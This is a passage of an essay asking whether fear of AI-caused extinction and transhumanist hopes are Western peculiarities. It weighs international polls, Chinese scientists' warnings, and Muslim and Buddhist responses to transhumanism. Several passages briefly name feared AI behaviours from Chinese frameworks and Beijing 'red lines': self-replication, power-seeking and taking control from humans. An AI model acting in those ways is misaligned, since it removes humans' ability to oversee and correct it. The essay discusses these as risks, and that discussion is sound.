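Few international surveys ask about loss of control. Ipsos did for its *Predictions 2025 Report* (2024), surveying 23,721 adults online in 33 countries, including China, in October and November 2024. On average, 35 per cent expected a rogue AI to cause significant disruption in the coming year, the same share as a year earlier.

An average of 35 per cent could hide a large difference between the West and everywhere else, but it limits how large. Sixteen of the 33 countries are Western, counting those in Europe plus the United States, Canada and Australia. If nobody in the other 17 had this fear, 72 per cent of people in the Western countries would need to have it for the average to be 35 per cent. If half of the people in the Western countries had it, about a fifth of people elsewhere would need to have it too.

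Some respondents may have been imagining a software accident rather than a machine that resists its makers. Ipsos was surprised that the figure had not risen after the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed millions of computers.

Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common concerns in Public First's poll of 15 countries, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors. GZERO Media reports that many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Seven of the countries were emerging economies, including Nigeria, India and Indonesia. GZERO Media gives these results for all the countries together, so we can't tell whether Nigerians mentioned loss of control as often as Germans did.

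In 2022, Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues measured acceptance and fear of AI separately, and found that a Chinese sample accepted AI more readily than a German one. But as Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) note in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, the study did not find the same difference in fear. Researchers who ask only about general attitudes could easily mistake greater enthusiasm for less fear.

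### Extinction

Polls about whether AI could cause human extinction have mostly surveyed Westerners. In September 2026, Politico published a poll conducted in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France. According to Vesti.az's Russian-language summary, *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*, 55 to 65 per cent of respondents in each country rated the risk of AI destroying humanity as moderate, substantial or almost inevitable. An average of 12 per cent chose "almost inevitable", and 22 to 33 per cent thought the risk was very low or nonexistent.

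These figures make the fear look very common in the West, but other questions make it look rare:

- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.
- Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. It found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues.
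- YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that when people chose the three likeliest causes of human extinction from a list, only 9 to 16 per cent in each country included robots or AI. Between 53 and 65 per cent included nuclear war.

These polls measured different things. People can say they are concerned about AI without giving anything up, but choosing AI as one of three causes means leaving out something else. A pollster could make Americans look either terrified or indifferent by picking the right question. So if one firm asks people in Boston whether they are concerned and another asks people in Bangkok to rank their priorities, we can learn little about either city from the difference between the results.

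Pooling polls does not solve this. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of surveys, gives an average agreement of 49.2 per cent for 13 questions about extinction or catastrophe, asked in ten countries. The average is 61.6 per cent for 12 questions about superintelligence and loss of control, but only 28.2 per cent for a separate group of five questions about extinction, asked in two countries.

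To test directly whether the fear of extinction from AI is peculiar to the West, pollsters would have to ask people in Lagos, Delhi, Shanghai and Chicago the same question in the same month. Until someone does that, polls can't show that it is. Most polls about extinction come from Western countries partly because polling firms have their customers there.

### Is culture the cause?

Even a real difference between two countries might have nothing to do with their traditions. Brauner and colleagues asked Germans and Chinese to rate short statements about what AI might do in the next decade. Each participant rated a random 15 of the 71 statements for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. As the researchers expected, the Germans were more cautious and the Chinese more optimistic about the benefits to society.

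More surprisingly, the two groups weighed risks and benefits differently. Perceived risk and perceived benefit had about equal weight in the overall judgement of the Chinese (coefficients of −0.46 and 0.48), while benefit had about twice the weight of risk for the Germans (0.72 against −0.34). The Germans saw more to worry about, but their worries had less influence on their overall judgement.

I would not base a theory of civilisations on this study. It had only 52 German and 60 Chinese participants, recruited because they were easy to reach, and about 11 Germans and 13 Chinese rated each statement. The researchers call their work exploratory and say they chose the two countries for convenience.

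They also cite a much larger survey by S. Wang (2025), which covered 20 countries and included the psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores for traits of national cultures, such as individualism. Individual characteristics explained most of the variation in people's views of AI. Men, younger people and people with more education were more positive. Young, educated men in different countries may therefore have more similar views of AI than people of different ages and education levels in the same country.

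Wang's result weakens the claim that culture decides what people think of AI, but the survey measured general attitudes, not fear of extinction. The result also relies on a single culture score for each country, which treats a Catholic in Kerala and a Sikh in Punjab as having the same culture. Such a crude measure will seem to explain little even if culture matters.

Wealth is another possible cause. In a 2021 study, Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 people in eight countries. Worry was the main response in the United States, Canada and Australia, and excitement in India, Brazil and Nigeria, while South Koreans stressed that AI was useful. Brauner and colleagues point out that differences between countries can reflect either culture or economics. People with secure office jobs may have more to lose from AI, and people who have trouble seeing a doctor may have more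 to gain. That would explain Nigerian optimism without appealing to Nigerian traditions, but it wouldn't explain why Japan, which is also rich, comes last in GlobeScan's ranking.

Frimpong (2024), in *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension*, describes more distinct regional fears. In this account, Westerners worry about privacy, ethics and existential risk, Africans about dependence on foreign companies and a new "data colonialism", and people in the Middle East about state surveillance. People in Japan see AI as a helper, while people in China see it as a tool of national strength.

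Frimpong's paper is a literature review. He searched databases in English, found about 1,700 records, and ended up with 150 works published between 2018 and 2023, ranging from academic articles to government reports. The paper contains no survey, so it can show what English-language writers have said about each region but not how many people there agree with them. For the claim that Westerners fear superintelligence, Frimpong cites an argument by one philosopher, Bostrom, rather than a sample of the public.

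The regional categories also overlap. The abstract lists job losses as an African and Asian concern, but the main text lists them first among Western concerns. Privacy appears under the West, Kenya and Latin America. The account of Africa is still useful, because people whose economies have long depended on foreign companies have a particular reason to worry about who owns the data and the machines, though they can also fear a rogue AI.

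### Chinese philosophers

An essay in Noema on Chinese philosophers describes the supposed calm more fully than Krikke does. Many of these philosophers, most of them trained in Confucianism, Daoism or Buddhism, worry that automation will reduce human freedom and leave people without a purpose. Others object to altering the human genome to make lives longer and healthier, so transhumanism has critics even within the tradition that produced the elixir. Confucians seem the most alarmed, because robots that care for old people could weaken the duties between parents and children.

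Noema's writer nevertheless thinks there has been much less panic in China than in the West about existential risk, and suggests three reasons:

1. Chinese traditions do not place humans above everything else. Daoists have always believed in immortals who are more capable than ordinary people, so an AI could be just another kind of super-being.
2. The *I Ching* (Book of Changes) teaches that change is the normal state of the world, so uncertainty is less frightening.
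3. All three traditions emphasise self-cultivation, so philosophers look for the problem in human conduct first. We can't make a moral AI, on this view, until we behave better ourselves.

The essay's writer also says that a human-centred outlook is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China. If so, the first reason, traditional humility about our place in nature, can't easily explain how most Chinese people feel about AI today. The second reason doesn't explain much either, since someone can accept that everything changes and still try to avoid being killed.

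The essay also mentions a simpler explanation, that many Chinese philosophers don't believe machines will become more intelligent than people. This is a disagreement about facts, and plenty of Western experts share this doubt. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments that guests made on an American podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. It found that optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what, not about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thinks people will develop countermeasures as AI improves, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control is impossible.

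The study did not compare cultures, so it doesn't show whether Chinese philosophers reason in the same way. But it does show that a person can be calm about AI without having a different idea of humanity's place in the universe. Calm is also common among AI researchers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* describes a survey in which only 3 per cent said their greatest worry was an out-of-control AI threatening human existence, though some of the others may rank it second or third.

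### Chinese scientists and officials

Some of China's leading computer scientists have publicly warned about the risk of human extinction from AI. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who moved to Tsinghua University, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority. So did Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

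In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" that no AI should cross. These included copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help, and unduly increasing its own power. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. That May, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan co-wrote an article in *Science* with other researchers, warning that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems and that the result could include human extinction.

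Yao and Zhang both earned doctorates in the United States and worked there for years, so they may have picked up the fear from American colleagues. Even so, these two eminent scientists in Beijing are evidence against Krikke's claim, which is about who finds the fear convincing rather than where it came from.

The same fear appears in official Chinese documents. In September 2024, the national committee for cybersecurity standards published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Its list of future risks includes an AI acquiring outside resources on its own, replicating itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and trying to take control from humans. The second version, from September 2025, adds a principle about preventing loss of control and refers to risks that threaten human survival and development.

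Neither version is legally binding. China's binding rules on AI mostly cover areas such as illegal content, the labelling of AI-generated material and the registration of algorithms. The government also wants AI adopted quickly, and a State Council plan from August 2025 aims for AI agents and similar products to exceed 70 per cent adoption by 2027. China may also talk about shared dangers for diplomatic reasons, because it wants more influence over international rules.

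These are good reasons not to take the documents as proof of what Chinese leaders privately believe. The same caution applies to warnings of extinction from American companies that then build larger models. In both countries, powerful people have described the danger in writing while speeding up the work that might cause it, so it would be odd to cite only the American warnings as evidence of a cultural obsession.

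### Geraci in Bangalore

Robert Geraci, who coined the term "apocalyptic AI", later tested his idea in India. He spent 2012–13 studying scientists and engineers in Bangalore and published the results in *Temples of Modernity* (2018). Religion was part of their work. During the festival of Ayudha Puja, for example, when Hindus honour their tools, people in laboratories and technology companies bless their machines. But Geraci found few who expected to upload their minds or were waiting for the Singularity, although transhumanist ideas had begun to circulate.

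This is some of the best evidence for the critics, because Geraci compared people in similar jobs. If Indian engineers know as much about computers as Californian ones and still don't hope to live on as software, technical knowledge alone can't explain the Californian hope. The difference fits his earlier suggestion that American engineers inherited from Christianity a wish to escape the body.

Geraci's research is weaker evidence about fear. He was studying a whole religious pattern in which machines save us from death, and someone can reject that pattern and still worry about losing control of AI. He also did the research about ten years before ChatGPT, when superhuman AI seemed remote to most engineers anywhere. Since then, young Indians have tied with young Americans at the top of GlobeScan's ranking. Perhaps Indians changed their minds as AI improved, or perhaps Bangalore's engineers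 were never typical of the country. Repeating the interviews now, in both Bangalore and California, would help show whether the difference has lasted.

### What surveys can't settle

GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that survey results depend heavily on how researchers frame their questions, whom they sample and when they ask. All three problems are worse in comparisons between countries.

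Translation is one problem for surveys about AI. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a question about AI safety may make people in Beijing think of hackers or spies. *Shikong*, "loss of control", is also the ordinary word for what happens when a car skids. Another problem, Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, is that awareness of AI varies so much across more than 140 countries that a question that is clear in one may be confusing in another.

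Countries also differ in how readily people agree with survey statements. In Ipsos's survey about 2026, Indonesians were the most likely of 30 nationalities to say they would exercise more, at 93 per cent, and the Japanese the least likely, at 45. Indonesians also came first, and the Japanese last, in planning to spend more time with family and friends. The same two countries came joint first and last in expecting AI to destroy jobs, so some of that difference may just reflect how readily people in each country agree. Comparing each country's worry about AI with its worry about other things, such as climate change, would help show how much.

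The samples are often unusual. Ipsos cautions that its online samples in countries such as India, Indonesia and Brazil are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports on more than 6,000 people in 70 countries and calls its samples representative. But 67 per cent of respondents use AI for emotional support at least once a month, which suggests that many are keen users of AI. The survey also averages fewer than 90 people per country.

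China, the country essayists most often contrast with the West, is missing from the surveys by Pew and Public First and from Ipsos's latest predictions. When pollsters do reach Chinese people, we can't be sure how freely respondents answer questions about a technology their government has made a national priority. Brauner and colleagues also cite research showing that Chinese media present AI more favourably than German media do. Differences in opinion could therefore come from recent media coverage rather than from Confucian tradition.

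Agreement can come from the media too. If teenagers in Nairobi and Toronto give the same answer about AI, they may have got it from the same films, such as *The Terminator*.

Western opinion also varies within and between countries, which makes it hard to describe as a single view. In Politico's poll, 44 per cent of Donald Trump's voters wanted to slow AI down, while 40 per cent thought the United States must keep up with other countries even if that brought more risk. In GlobeScan's survey, the gap between young Americans and young Italians was 27 percentage points, the same as between young Americans and young Chinese.

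People who share a fear may have very different amounts of power to act on it. Pew Research Center found that in the median country 53 per cent of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China, although most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. In India, 89 per cent trusted their own government to do so, the highest share in any country surveyed. India's government can regulate AI sold in India, but it has little say over what a company in California or Hangzhou builds.

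## Are the critics, or those who answer them, parochial?

To find out whether a particular critic has judged everyone by one culture's standards, we have to read what that critic wrote, because we can't learn this from surveys. We should read the people who answer the critics just as closely for the same fault.

### What does Torres want instead?

Brennan thinks the TESCREAL label is somewhat useful. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon get very strange, and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant hearing about American politics would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about elections and free speech. By saying that people who talk mostly to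 one another stop noticing what they all assume, Brennan grants that Silicon Valley is parochial in at least one way.

Brennan's strongest complaint is about Torres's alternative. In one article, Torres calls for us "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and in another for an end to economic growth and to attempts to control nature. Brennan replies that for most of history only half of children lived to 15, compared with 96 per cent now, and that growth is the only effective remedy anyone has found for poverty. Premature babies and people on ventilators survive because doctors control nature.

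This is probably the best evidence that Torres is parochial, although Brennan doesn't use the word. If growth stopped everywhere tomorrow, Belgians would stay comfortable while most people in Burundi would stay extremely poor. Anyone who objects to Californians planning humanity's future without asking should also object to stopping growth without asking Burundians. But Brennan allows that Torres may have meant something milder, such as avoiding unusually dangerous technologies, and many campaigners against growth exempt poor countries. If Torres would exempt them too, this part of the counter-charge fails.

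Brennan also argues that much of the quarrel is about facts. Someone who expects AI to wipe us out within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change. Someone who doesn't expect this won't, but may care just as much about future people, as Torres does. Brennan concludes that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like". That goes too far, because Gebru and Torres also object to a few rich companies choosing for everyone. Brennan partly agrees with that objection and wants to hear from more people "who didn't obsessively read science fiction novels when they were 16".

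### Futurists on the left

James Hughes, a transhumanist sociologist, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, gave a left-wing answer to the critics in a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They share some of the critics' complaints about Silicon Valley's elite, but accuse them of imagining a cabal behind seven philosophies, each of which also has a progressive wing. They fear that condemning all seven will discourage the left from thinking about the future. They discussed the subject again on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), a podcast episode about what could replace "bourgeois futurism".

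It is unfair to call Gebru and Torres's argument a "conspiracy theory". They mostly describe public memberships, donations and writings, which require no secret plan, and nearly all seven labels have applied to Bostrom or Yudkowsky at some time.

Hughes and Sennesh are right about the progressive wing, though. In *Technoprogressive Worldbuilding*, Hughes and a colleague trace their ideas from Enlightenment theories of progress to Alexander Bogdanov and the "God Builders", Bolsheviks who wanted a religion centred on humanity's future powers. Bogdanov, a physician and rival of Lenin, founded an institute for blood transfusion in Moscow. He hoped that exchanging blood would rejuvenate people, and died in 1928 after exchanging his own with a sick student. His experiments closely resemble what some longevity enthusiasts in California have tried since, but he was a communist who saw sharing blood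 as a form of comradeship.

Left-wing transhumanists have had to contend with libertarians in their own movement. In an interview, *Left Transhumanism*, Hughes remembers that when the investor Peter Thiel's money began to reach the World Transhumanist Association, members started talking about "seasteading", or building floating settlements beyond the reach of governments. Hughes wanted treatments for ageing that everyone could get, "not just people who fly to an offshore island". The guest, who argues for left-wing policies inside a transhumanist party, says that many in the movement still want to leave society behind and that the party's leaders are libertarians. Critics who describe transhumanism as a rich man's project have therefore overlooked some transhumanists, but they are right about who has the money.

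Left futurism is also a weak answer to the charge of Western bias. Hughes described transhumanism to Buddhistdoor Global as the "enlightenment narrative of techno-optimism" applied to biotechnology. Replacing Californian libertarians with European socialists would change the movement's politics but leave it largely Western.

### A family tree for the critics

The writer of *The Great Idolatry* uses Gebru and Torres's method against them. The essay gives the name "R9PRESENTATIONALism" to a bundle of 23 attitudes that it finds among critics of technology, including a love of storytelling, respect for tradition, distrust of universal principles and a preference for local action. It then gives the bundle a history:

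1. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, Jesuits and later some Anglicans attacked Calvinists and Jansenists. They opposed predestination, and thought that beauty, ritual and old institutions let limited human beings take part in the divine.
2. After the French Revolution, conservatives such as Edmund Burke turned these arguments against the Enlightenment. Hostility to predestination became hostility to determinism.
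3. Nineteenth-century artists adopted the outlook, at first in sympathy with aristocrats who disliked the market. Later writers and scholars used it to defend the arts against the new social sciences.
4. From the 1960s, activists on the left took it over without noticing that it had come from the right.

Online commenters found this interesting but asked how they could check it, and the writer agreed that it needed more sources. One commenter wondered whether it was satire. The writer explained that the target was vocal critics of technology such as Gebru and Torres, who oppose belief in the Singularity and tie it to the whole ideology of progress. A reader answered that Gebru and Torres do not oppose progress as such. They accuse a particular group of racism, of using fantasies about progress for its own ends, and of ignoring who benefits. People can make these accusations without any Jesuit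 influence.

The writer's description fits Torres, who has called for a halt to innovation, better than it fits Gebru, a computer scientist who founded an AI research institute.

The essay also says that most attacks on TESCREAL repackage Martin Heidegger's view that death gives life its meaning. Some critics have certainly read Heidegger, but the *Zhuangzi* recommended accepting death more than two thousand years before he was born, as did the Stoics, so a critic who accepts death need not have learned it from him. The writer is relying on a broad resemblance, which is weak evidence of influence here, as it was for Kurzweil's supposed debt to Joachim of Fiore.

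The accusation that critics tolerate every religion except transhumanism fits some critics better than others. It does not fit Torres well, because Torres has also spent years worrying about Christian and Islamic apocalypses. *The End*, Torres's 2016 book on religion and the apocalypse, warned that believers who welcome the end of the world might use new technologies to bring it about. The accusation fits better when critics use "religious" as an insult for Kurzweil but praise the spirituality of the people he might displace.

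### "Californian ideological blinders"

The accusation of parochialism is most explicit in *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026). Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, reviews two books by critics of transhumanism. One is *More Everything Forever*, in which the science journalist Adam Becker attacks Silicon Valley's plans for AI and space. Ćirković says Becker's "Californian ideological blinders" keep him from seeing that transhumanism is a much wider "intercultural phenomenon".

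The review doesn't name any transhumanists from other cultures to support its claim that transhumanism is intercultural. It also defines transhumanism very broadly, as any thought or action that assumes people can rationally improve the human condition through knowledge. Even a village that starts boiling its drinking water meets that definition, so it isn't surprising that the review finds transhumanism across cultures.

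Ćirković's best evidence is that Becker writes a great deal about science fiction but doesn't mention Stanisław Lem from Poland, the Strugatsky brothers from the Soviet Union or Liu Cixin from China, who all wrote major novels about humanity's place in the universe. That omission is a real gap in a history of how people have imagined the future, but it matters less in a book about what Silicon Valley's executives believe. If those executives grew up on *Star Trek*, Becker should study *Star Trek*. The omission would make him parochial only if he concluded that nobody outside California had imagined such futures.

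Ćirković also notices that Becker uses "we" for the whole of humanity, and says that Becker and other sceptics about space settlement complain when their opponents do this. If so, Becker is clearly applying the standard unevenly, but the review doesn't quote any passage in which Becker makes the complaint.

Ćirković also criticizes the political theorist Charles Rubin, who wrote that the party of posthumanity "gives up on mankind, which it barely understands". Ćirković asks who understands humanity better, and who invited anyone to speak for it. He suspects that Rubin would answer cultural conservatives, which "seems awfully parochial" outside America. Both questions are fair, but Rubin could ask transhumanists the second one too, since nobody invited them to speak for humanity.

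Near the end, Ćirković worries that the world's cultures are becoming more alike. While cultures still differ, a society that adopts a destructive ideology can collapse and serve as a warning to the rest, but in a uniform world everybody might adopt it at once. He has in mind radical environmentalists who would welcome human extinction. His reasoning also applies to transhumanism. If most of humanity made some irreversible change to its children's brains and the change turned out badly, we would be glad that some people had refused it. Critics who want each people to develop its own kind of AI could make almost the same argument.

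### A Muslim at the transhumanist table

Defenders of transhumanism who collect parallels from other cultures can be parochial too, if they value those cultures only for their resemblance to transhumanism. Roy Jackson, a British philosopher of religion, has become the main example in a dispute about Islam. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, the first chapter of *Muslim and Supermuslim*, Jackson (2020) imagines a round table where Bostrom, Kurzweil and More sit with representatives of Christianity, Buddhism, Daoism and other religions, and asks what a Muslim could contribute. Few transhumanists have been Muslims. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2004 and 2005, about eleven of the 1,100 who replied were Muslims.

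Jackson defines transhumanism by two features, an endless capacity to go beyond ourselves and a "god-like" character. On this definition, Muslims have been involved in the debate for most of their history, so he wants to "reclaim" it for Islam. Some of his evidence is about direct influence rather than similar ideas. Transhumanists often claim Pico della Mirandola as a forerunner, and Jackson points out that Pico acknowledged a debt to the medieval Islamic philosophers Ibn Sina and Ibn Rushd. Part of the Western tradition that transhumanists claim therefore draws on philosophy from Persia and Muslim Spain.

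Jackson is impatient with Muslims who search the Qur'an for permission. For example, the scholar Aisha Musa approaches life extension through Noah, who according to the Qur'an lived among his people for 950 years. The medieval commentator al-Razi used this verse against physicians who said nobody could live past 120, and called Noah's extra years a divine gift. Jackson agrees that the verse lets Muslims conceive of much longer lives. But he thinks people can make the Qur'an support either side, and would rather read Noah as a hero whose story shows what humans might aspire to. He says it is no wonder that transhumanists remain sceptical about Islam if all Muslims can offer is a list of what the Qur'an allows.

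In *Muslim, Not Supermuslim*, Ali (2024) replies that Jackson is assimilating Islam to a Western project. Jackson writes that "we want Islam to be taken seriously", and Ali asks by whom, if not by transhumanists. This is a good question. A Muslim who thinks the Qur'an is the word of God has every reason to consult it about living for 900 years. Anyone who calls this a poor contribution because it would bore Bostrom is judging Islamic thought by Bostrom's interests.

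Ali also objects to the definition, which doesn't mention genetics, robotics or any other technology. Ali asks why endless self-transcendence should count as transhumanism rather than, say, Sufism, the mystical tradition of Islam. Sufis write about the *insān al-kāmil*, the Perfect Human, who comes closer to God through an inner change. Jackson links this figure to the transhuman through Nietzsche and the poet and philosopher Muhammad Iqbal, but wonders whether he is pushing the analogies too far, and Ali thinks he is. Iqbal drew on other European philosophers besides Nietzsche, and Ali says Iqbal would have firmly rejected Nietzsche's ranking of races.

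The four affirmations that Jackson drafts for a future Muslim Transhumanist Association offer further evidence for Ali's view. The second, about seeking growth "along every dimension of our humanity", matches an affirmation by the Christian Transhumanist Association almost word for word, so on this point, at least, the Muslim association would be repeating the Christian one.

Ali is less fair in saying that Jackson aims to help create a posthuman successor to humanity. In his first chapter, Jackson calls posthumanism "not at all desirable", because being free from the human would mean having no identity, which he equates with death. But Ali quotes a later passage in which Jackson expects humans to become cyborgs and "in time, the posthuman". Either Jackson is inconsistent or he is predicting something he doesn't want.

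The larger claim, that transhumanism is a technological form of white supremacy, is harder to accept. Ali cites a 2013 survey in which 85.4 per cent of transhumanists described themselves as white, 3.3 per cent as Asian and 1 per cent as black. These figures support the complaint about representation. But Ali calls Indian transhumanists an exception that proves the rule, and suggests that they speak "regional dialects" of a white language. If every supporter from outside the West counts as assimilated, no number of them could be evidence against the claim. This also denies them reasons of their own, although they may want longer lives for the same reasons as anyone else.

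Ali treats Hughes similarly. Hughes has called transhumanism a modern expression of "ancient and transcultural aspirations" and a form of "Enlightenment techno-utopianism". Ali cites the first description as an example of transhumanists appropriating other people's pasts. But both descriptions can be true, since the wish may be ancient and widespread while the movement is modern and European.

Borrowing from another culture can't be wrong in itself, because Ali does it too. *A Butlerian Hauntology* (Ali, 2025) uses Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels to motivate an Islamic response to AI. In the novels' backstory, humans rise up against thinking machines in the "Butlerian Jihad". Herbert was an American who took the word *jihad*, and much else, from Muslims. If a Muslim can make good use of an American novel, a Muslim could in principle make good use of an American longevity drug. Ali therefore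 needs to show that accepting the drug also means accepting someone else's idea of a good life.

### Muslims who object on other grounds

Other Muslim writers reject transhumanism for reasons that have little to do with race. Ali quotes Ferrero, who holds that spiritual realisation means overcoming individual consciousness before God, the only reality, and that transhumanism is "moved by another spirit". Al-Kassimi calls transhumanism anti-theist and anti-human. The British theologian Abdal Hakim Murad, whom Jackson cites, thinks that scientific excesses that could end the human species as we know it matter more than religious fundamentalism or a clash of civilisations. Murad shares the fear of losing humanity with many people in AI safety, but he also fears the posthumans that transhumanists hope to become.

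Jackson reports that Musa and Hamid Mavani both read Islam's revealed sources as potentially allowing several transhumanist aims within ethical limits, and that Mavani stresses that humans must not overstep the boundaries God has set. According to Ali, Hijazi bases a favourable view of transhumanism on the Islamic idea of balance. Ali calls this view assimilationist too.

These writers disagree partly about who has authority. Jackson gives philosophers and poets more weight than the law. Ali rejects this contrast between creative and rule-bound Islam, because Muslims have interpreted the law itself in many creative ways. An outsider who quotes any one of them as "the Islamic view" has taken a side, probably without knowing it.

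### Would a longer life be a longer trap?

In Buddhistdoor Global's *To Keep or Not to Keep?*, Raymond Lam, a Buddhist layman born in Hong Kong, finds something noble in transhumanism and agrees that death is an ill that people can overcome. But Lam believes in rebirth, and on this view a human life is a rare opportunity to escape *samsara*, the cycle of death and rebirth. People who live forever as androids or software may have locked themselves into that cycle. Lam adds that this might not apply if they could practise Buddhism in their upgraded bodies.

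Hughes, a former Buddhist monk, starts his reply from this exception. IEET, the institute he directs, quotes him as saying that longer lives would give us more chance to see "that there's no self living them". The two men may disagree mainly about psychology, specifically whether someone with a thousand years to live would spend them meditating or put it off for centuries.

With Michael LaTorra, a Zen priest, Hughes has also promoted the idea of a "cyborg Buddha", who would use brain technologies to let go of craving. In *Buddhism and Our Posthuman Future*, Hughes (2019) argues that Buddhists will have distinct advantages over followers of other religions in adapting to enhancement.

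The philosopher Benjamin Ross argues in a 2019 dissertation that this project gets Buddhism backwards. Buddhists analyse a person into five changing components: the body, sensations, thoughts, impulses and consciousness. They hold that none of these is a permanent self, and that people suffer because they cling to the idea of having one. Hughes concludes that we are free to redesign the components. Ross replies that someone who tries to assemble five ideal components is still building a self, and will cling to that self too.

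This objection is strong against wanting to become a superior being, but weaker against a hypothetical treatment that only reduced clinging. In 2005 the Dalai Lama told neuroscientists in Washington that if an electrode could safely remove negative emotions without harming the critical mind, he would be the first patient.

Several scholars think Buddhism and transhumanism can help each other. Tormen (2023), in *Buddhism Has Always Been Posthuman*, argues that Buddhism, especially the Mahāyāna branch found across East Asia and Tibet, is open to human enhancement, and that Buddhists could teach transhumanists more about the causes of suffering. Brady (2023), in *Ethics of Enhancement*, describes Buddhist and transhumanist methods as distinct but converging.

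Evans (2014) disagrees in *If You See a Cyborg in the Road, Kill the Buddha*. Many transhumanists treat meditation as a tool for upgrading the mind, but Sōtō Zen practitioners meditate without trying to gain anything. Evans quotes the thirteenth-century master Dōgen, who taught that practising as a buddha does not mean seeking to make a buddha. Evans also warns transhumanists against using an "oriental mystique" to romanticize their movement. To its credit, Hughes's institute published this attack on its own project in its journal.

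But Evans mistakenly treats Buddhism as uniform. The essay generalises from Sōtō Zen to Buddhism as a whole, calling seated Zen meditation "the core practice of Buddhism", though most Buddhists have never practised it. Millions in East Asia instead call on the Buddha Amitābha for rebirth in his Pure Land. Evans mentions them only in passing, likening their hope of transformation to the transhumanist one.

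### Who counts as a voice from outside the West?

Lam's main objection depends on the idea of rebirth, and Ferrero's on a Sufi understanding of God. Neither could have come from Burke or Heidegger, so criticism of transhumanism is not merely Western. Transhumanist aims are not merely Western either. The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen expected people to merge with computers and become Daoist immortals, and Ni has described a huge Chinese readership for stories about similar transformations.

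To judge whether people's views are Western, it is more useful to ask whether their reasons would make sense to someone who had never been to the West than to ask where they studied or worked. Lam's and Qian's reasons would both make sense to such a person. Qian studied at Caltech, so a critic might say that he learned transhumanist ambitions from Americans. But Lam studied in Brisbane and London, and Ali works at the Open University in England and draws on American critical race theory, so the same argument would make their objections Western too.

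Some of the evidence defenders cite to show that "Buddhists welcome enhancement" comes mostly from Westerners. Hughes and LaTorra are Americans, and Tormen works in Venice. They may be right about what Buddhist teachings permit, but their agreement is very little evidence of what people in Thailand or Sri Lanka want.

The critics are not easy to classify either. Gebru grew up in Ethiopia, so it would be odd to say that she knows only the West, although her work on TESCREAL is about American and British institutions. That focus is reasonable for someone who wants to hold those institutions to account. The charge of parochialism is justified when critics say that only such institutions could have produced these hopes. Buben comes close to saying this when he traces the wish for personal immortality to John Locke.

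### "Indigenous wisdom" and "Eastern harmony"

Torres recommends Indigenous wisdom, humility and "attunement to nature", and Brennan complains that Torres gives very few specifics. The complaint is fair, and Indigenous people have even more reason to make it than Brennan does. The United Nations counts more than 5,000 Indigenous groups, and they do not share a policy on technology. In Alaska, many Iñupiat leaders on the Arctic coast support drilling for oil in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge because oil pays for schools and clinics, while the neighbouring Gwich'in oppose it to protect the caribou they hunt. We can't decide which of them to follow by appealing to "Indigenous wisdom", and anyone who tries will probably choose the group that already agrees with them.

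Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota writers do this better in their proposals for AI. They write as members of particular nations and explain which teachings they are using. Some ask whether people could treat machines as kin, although outsiders often expect them to be hostile to technology.

The word "harmony" raises the same problem in writing about China. It is an important Confucian ideal, but it was also a government slogan in the 2000s, when "harmonious society" became official policy and internet users began to say that posts deleted by censors had been "harmonised". An essayist who contrasts Eastern harmony with Western anxiety may be describing the philosophy, the slogan or neither. Some Confucian philosophers are also anxious about technology, and worry that care robots will weaken children's duties to their parents.

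Transhumanists flatter Eastern traditions as well. According to Jackson, they have been much more willing to embrace Buddhism and Confucianism than the Abrahamic religions, and Max More groups Confucianism with secular humanism because neither needs the supernatural. That description leaves out the Confucians who sacrificed to Heaven and to their ancestors, as Chinese emperors did until the twentieth century. Jackson, however, openly disagrees with Buddhists when he says there is "nothing consoling" in lacking an "I".

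People on both sides also adopt a tradition's conclusions without its premises. Lam concludes that endless life is a trap because people who don't escape will be reborn. A secular critic might like that conclusion, but a critic who doesn't believe in rebirth needs another reason for it. Hughes has a similar difficulty. In Tricycle's *Cyborg Buddha*, he describes himself as an "agnostic Buddhist" who wants to unite the European Enlightenment with the Buddhist kind. He can keep the teaching that there is no permanent self, because Buddhists offer arguments for it that anyone can examine. But if he doesn't rely on rebirth, he can't assume that Buddhists who do will value a longer life as he does.

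## Does an idea's origin or spread tell us whether it is true?

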